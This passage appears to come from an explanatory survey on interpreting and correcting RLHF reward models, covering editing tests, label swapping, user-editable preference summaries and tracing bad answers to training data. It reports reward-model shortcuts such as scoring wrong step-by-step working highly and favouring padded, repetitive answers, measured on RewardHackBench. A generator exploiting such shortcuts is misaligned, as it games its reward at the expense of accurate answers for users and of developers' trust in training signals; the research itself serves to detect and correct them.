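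The researchers also used these tests to train the explainer with DPO, treating explanations that passed both tests as preferred outputs and others as rejected ones. For one reward model, training raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32% to 48%. The share for GPT-4o's explanations was 36%. Across three reward models and three versions of the explainer, the share after training was between 38% and 48%, so most explanations still failed at least one test.

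In one example, the reward model had evidently learned a shortcut, giving higher scores to responses that showed their working even when the working was wrong. The prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. One response works through several steps and concludes that v = 24, while the other only states that v = 4. Both are wrong, but the reward model gave the first 4.8 and the second 2.4. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the short response raised its score by 1.3, and removing the steps from the long one lowered its score by 3.6.

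Passing both tests is not conclusive, because a score change of any size in the right direction counts as a pass and an edit can change more than one thing. In another example, the proposed behaviour was asking the user which type of wave they meant. Adding this question to a weak response raised its score by 2.5, but the edit also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. Removing the equivalent request from a good response lowered its score by only 0.3, so much of the 2.5 increase may have come from the deletion.

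*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* takes a different approach and builds readable features into the reward model itself.

 The design in this 2025 paper needs only ordinary comparisons for training, and developers can trace each score to a small number of features.

### Correcting the reward model

Once developers know what a reward model has learned, they can try to change it. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which their refusal feature was strongest and swapped the winning and losing responses. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, a reward model trained on the original votes chose the safe response 8.9% of the time. One trained after the swap chose it 46.2% of the time, with no clear loss on other tests. Swapping the responses overrides users' votes, so it depends on the developer's judgement that safety should come first.

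*RewardExplainer* corrects reward models with new comparisons. In cases where the reward model disagreed with human raters, the researchers looked for behaviours that passed both editing tests. One was padding, such as following "You can expect around 70% accuracy" with a second sentence that repeats the estimate. They added such behaviours to responses that people had already rejected and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better response, so the padded examples directly target a preference for length.

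The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such shortcuts. The middle column shows the effect of training on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

| Reward model | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Extra training of any kind accounted for more than half of each improvement. The targeted data added about three points for the first two models and less than half a point for the third. On a test of general judgement, one reward model improved by 1.7 points and the other two lost 1.3 and 0.4. Neither study trained a generator against its corrected reward model, so these results do not show that generated text would improve.

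### Letting people edit the inference

The person who made a choice may know which explanation of it is right. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method that states a model's inferences in plain language and lets that person correct them. Suppose someone chooses a tense thriller over a light comedy. The model might infer that they love suspense and prefer to avoid humour. If they like comedies but wanted suspense tonight, they can remove the statement about humour.

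To find suitable dimensions, a language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condenses them into a short list, such as "emotional depth" and "action intensity". It then compares options on each dimension, and the researchers find the direction in the embeddings that best matches its comparisons. A person's preferences become a list of weights θ, one for each dimension. The method chooses the weights that minimise

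−Σ log σ(θ · u) + (a/2) · ‖θ‖² + (b/2) · ‖θ − θ̄‖²

u is the difference between the chosen and the rejected option on each dimension, and the sum runs over all the person's choices. The first term is the usual pairwise loss, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls the weights towards θ̄, which summarises the statements the person has accepted or changed. a and b set the strength of the last two terms. If b is zero, the model learns only from the person's choices.

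In two experiments, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. Some saw no statements, some could keep or remove three statements after each choice, and others could adjust each statement on a five-level scale. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the model's accuracy at predicting choices it had not learned from.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
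|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding kept or removed statements | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding adjusted statements | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named dimensions helped most, even before any editing. Editing usually added a few points, mainly when the model had seen few choices, so people could supply information their choices had not yet revealed. But they could only respond to statements the model offered, and those statements may have left out their real reason.

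Removing statements about films did not improve predictions, but participants clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their tastes. As with explanations trained on preferences, people's approval did not reliably indicate usefulness.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the method, without human participants, to language model responses, using dimensions such as conciseness and structure. Fifteen dimensions captured 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15 to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Preferences about generated text may therefore be harder to summarise with a short list of dimensions. The experiments tested predictions of people's choices, and no generator learned from the edits.

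### Tracing a bad answer to its source

A generator may also learn something different from what its feedback rewards. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* compares the two by training small models, called probes, to estimate the feedback signal from a generator's internal activity. Developers can also start from a bad answer and look for the judgements that led to it, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) do in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*.

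Their method uses the features that a reward model computes just before its final score. For each training comparison, it subtracts the rejected response's features from the preferred response's. It then searches for a small set of nearby comparisons whose weighted average reproduces the features of the bad answer, or comes as close as the training data allow. For example, two comparisons with reward gaps of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25 together account for a reward of 1.75.

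In one example, a user who wants to look professional asks what to wear to an interview at a relaxed coffee shop, and the generator suggests leggings or high-rise jeans with a loose T-shirt. The method traces this answer partly to a comparison in which someone had asked for comfortable, casual trousers and the rater had preferred a response that recommended leggings. The rater's reason could not have explained the bad answer, because the advice was reasonable for the original question and the model generalised badly from it.

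Deleting the comparison would also lose its good effects, so Liu and colleagues instead reverse its influence on the reward model by training in the opposite direction. They then train the generator against the altered reward model, using only prompts that had produced bad answers. A penalty discourages changes to the generator's other answers.

They checked 500 prompts for each combination of task and generator, and classed 24 to 29% of the answers as unsatisfactory. The method traced these answers to about 2% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each generator's output to the pre-RLHF model's output on new prompts. PPO and ReMax are two reinforcement learning algorithms.

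| Task and generator | PPO | PPO, corrected | ReMax | ReMax, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, OPT 1.3B | 68.0% | 78.5% | 66.9% | 76.1% |
| Dialogue, Pythia 2.8B | 67.5% | 76.5% | 66.8% | 80.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 70.4% | 79.2% | 71.2% | 80.4% |
| Summaries, Llama 2 7B | 68.4% | 72.5% | 67.9% | 78.1% |

The correction improved generated text by 4 to 13 points in every case. This is the most direct evidence here that explaining what a model learned can lead to better output, although the generators were small and other models judged the text.

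The improvement is weaker evidence that the explanations were right. Liu and colleagues treat it as a sign of fidelity, but the corrected generators also received extra training on prompts they had answered badly. The main results do not include a generator that received the same extra training after unlearning randomly chosen comparisons. The method also assumes that the reward model scored the bad answers highly. A generator can produce a poor answer because it has not learned to write a better one, and then the traced comparisons would not be the cause.

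The corresponding test for overused words would be to change the feedback, retrain the generator and count the words again. Juzek and Ward suggest recruiting more varied raters or rebalancing the data after collection, but they did not train a model to test either suggestion.
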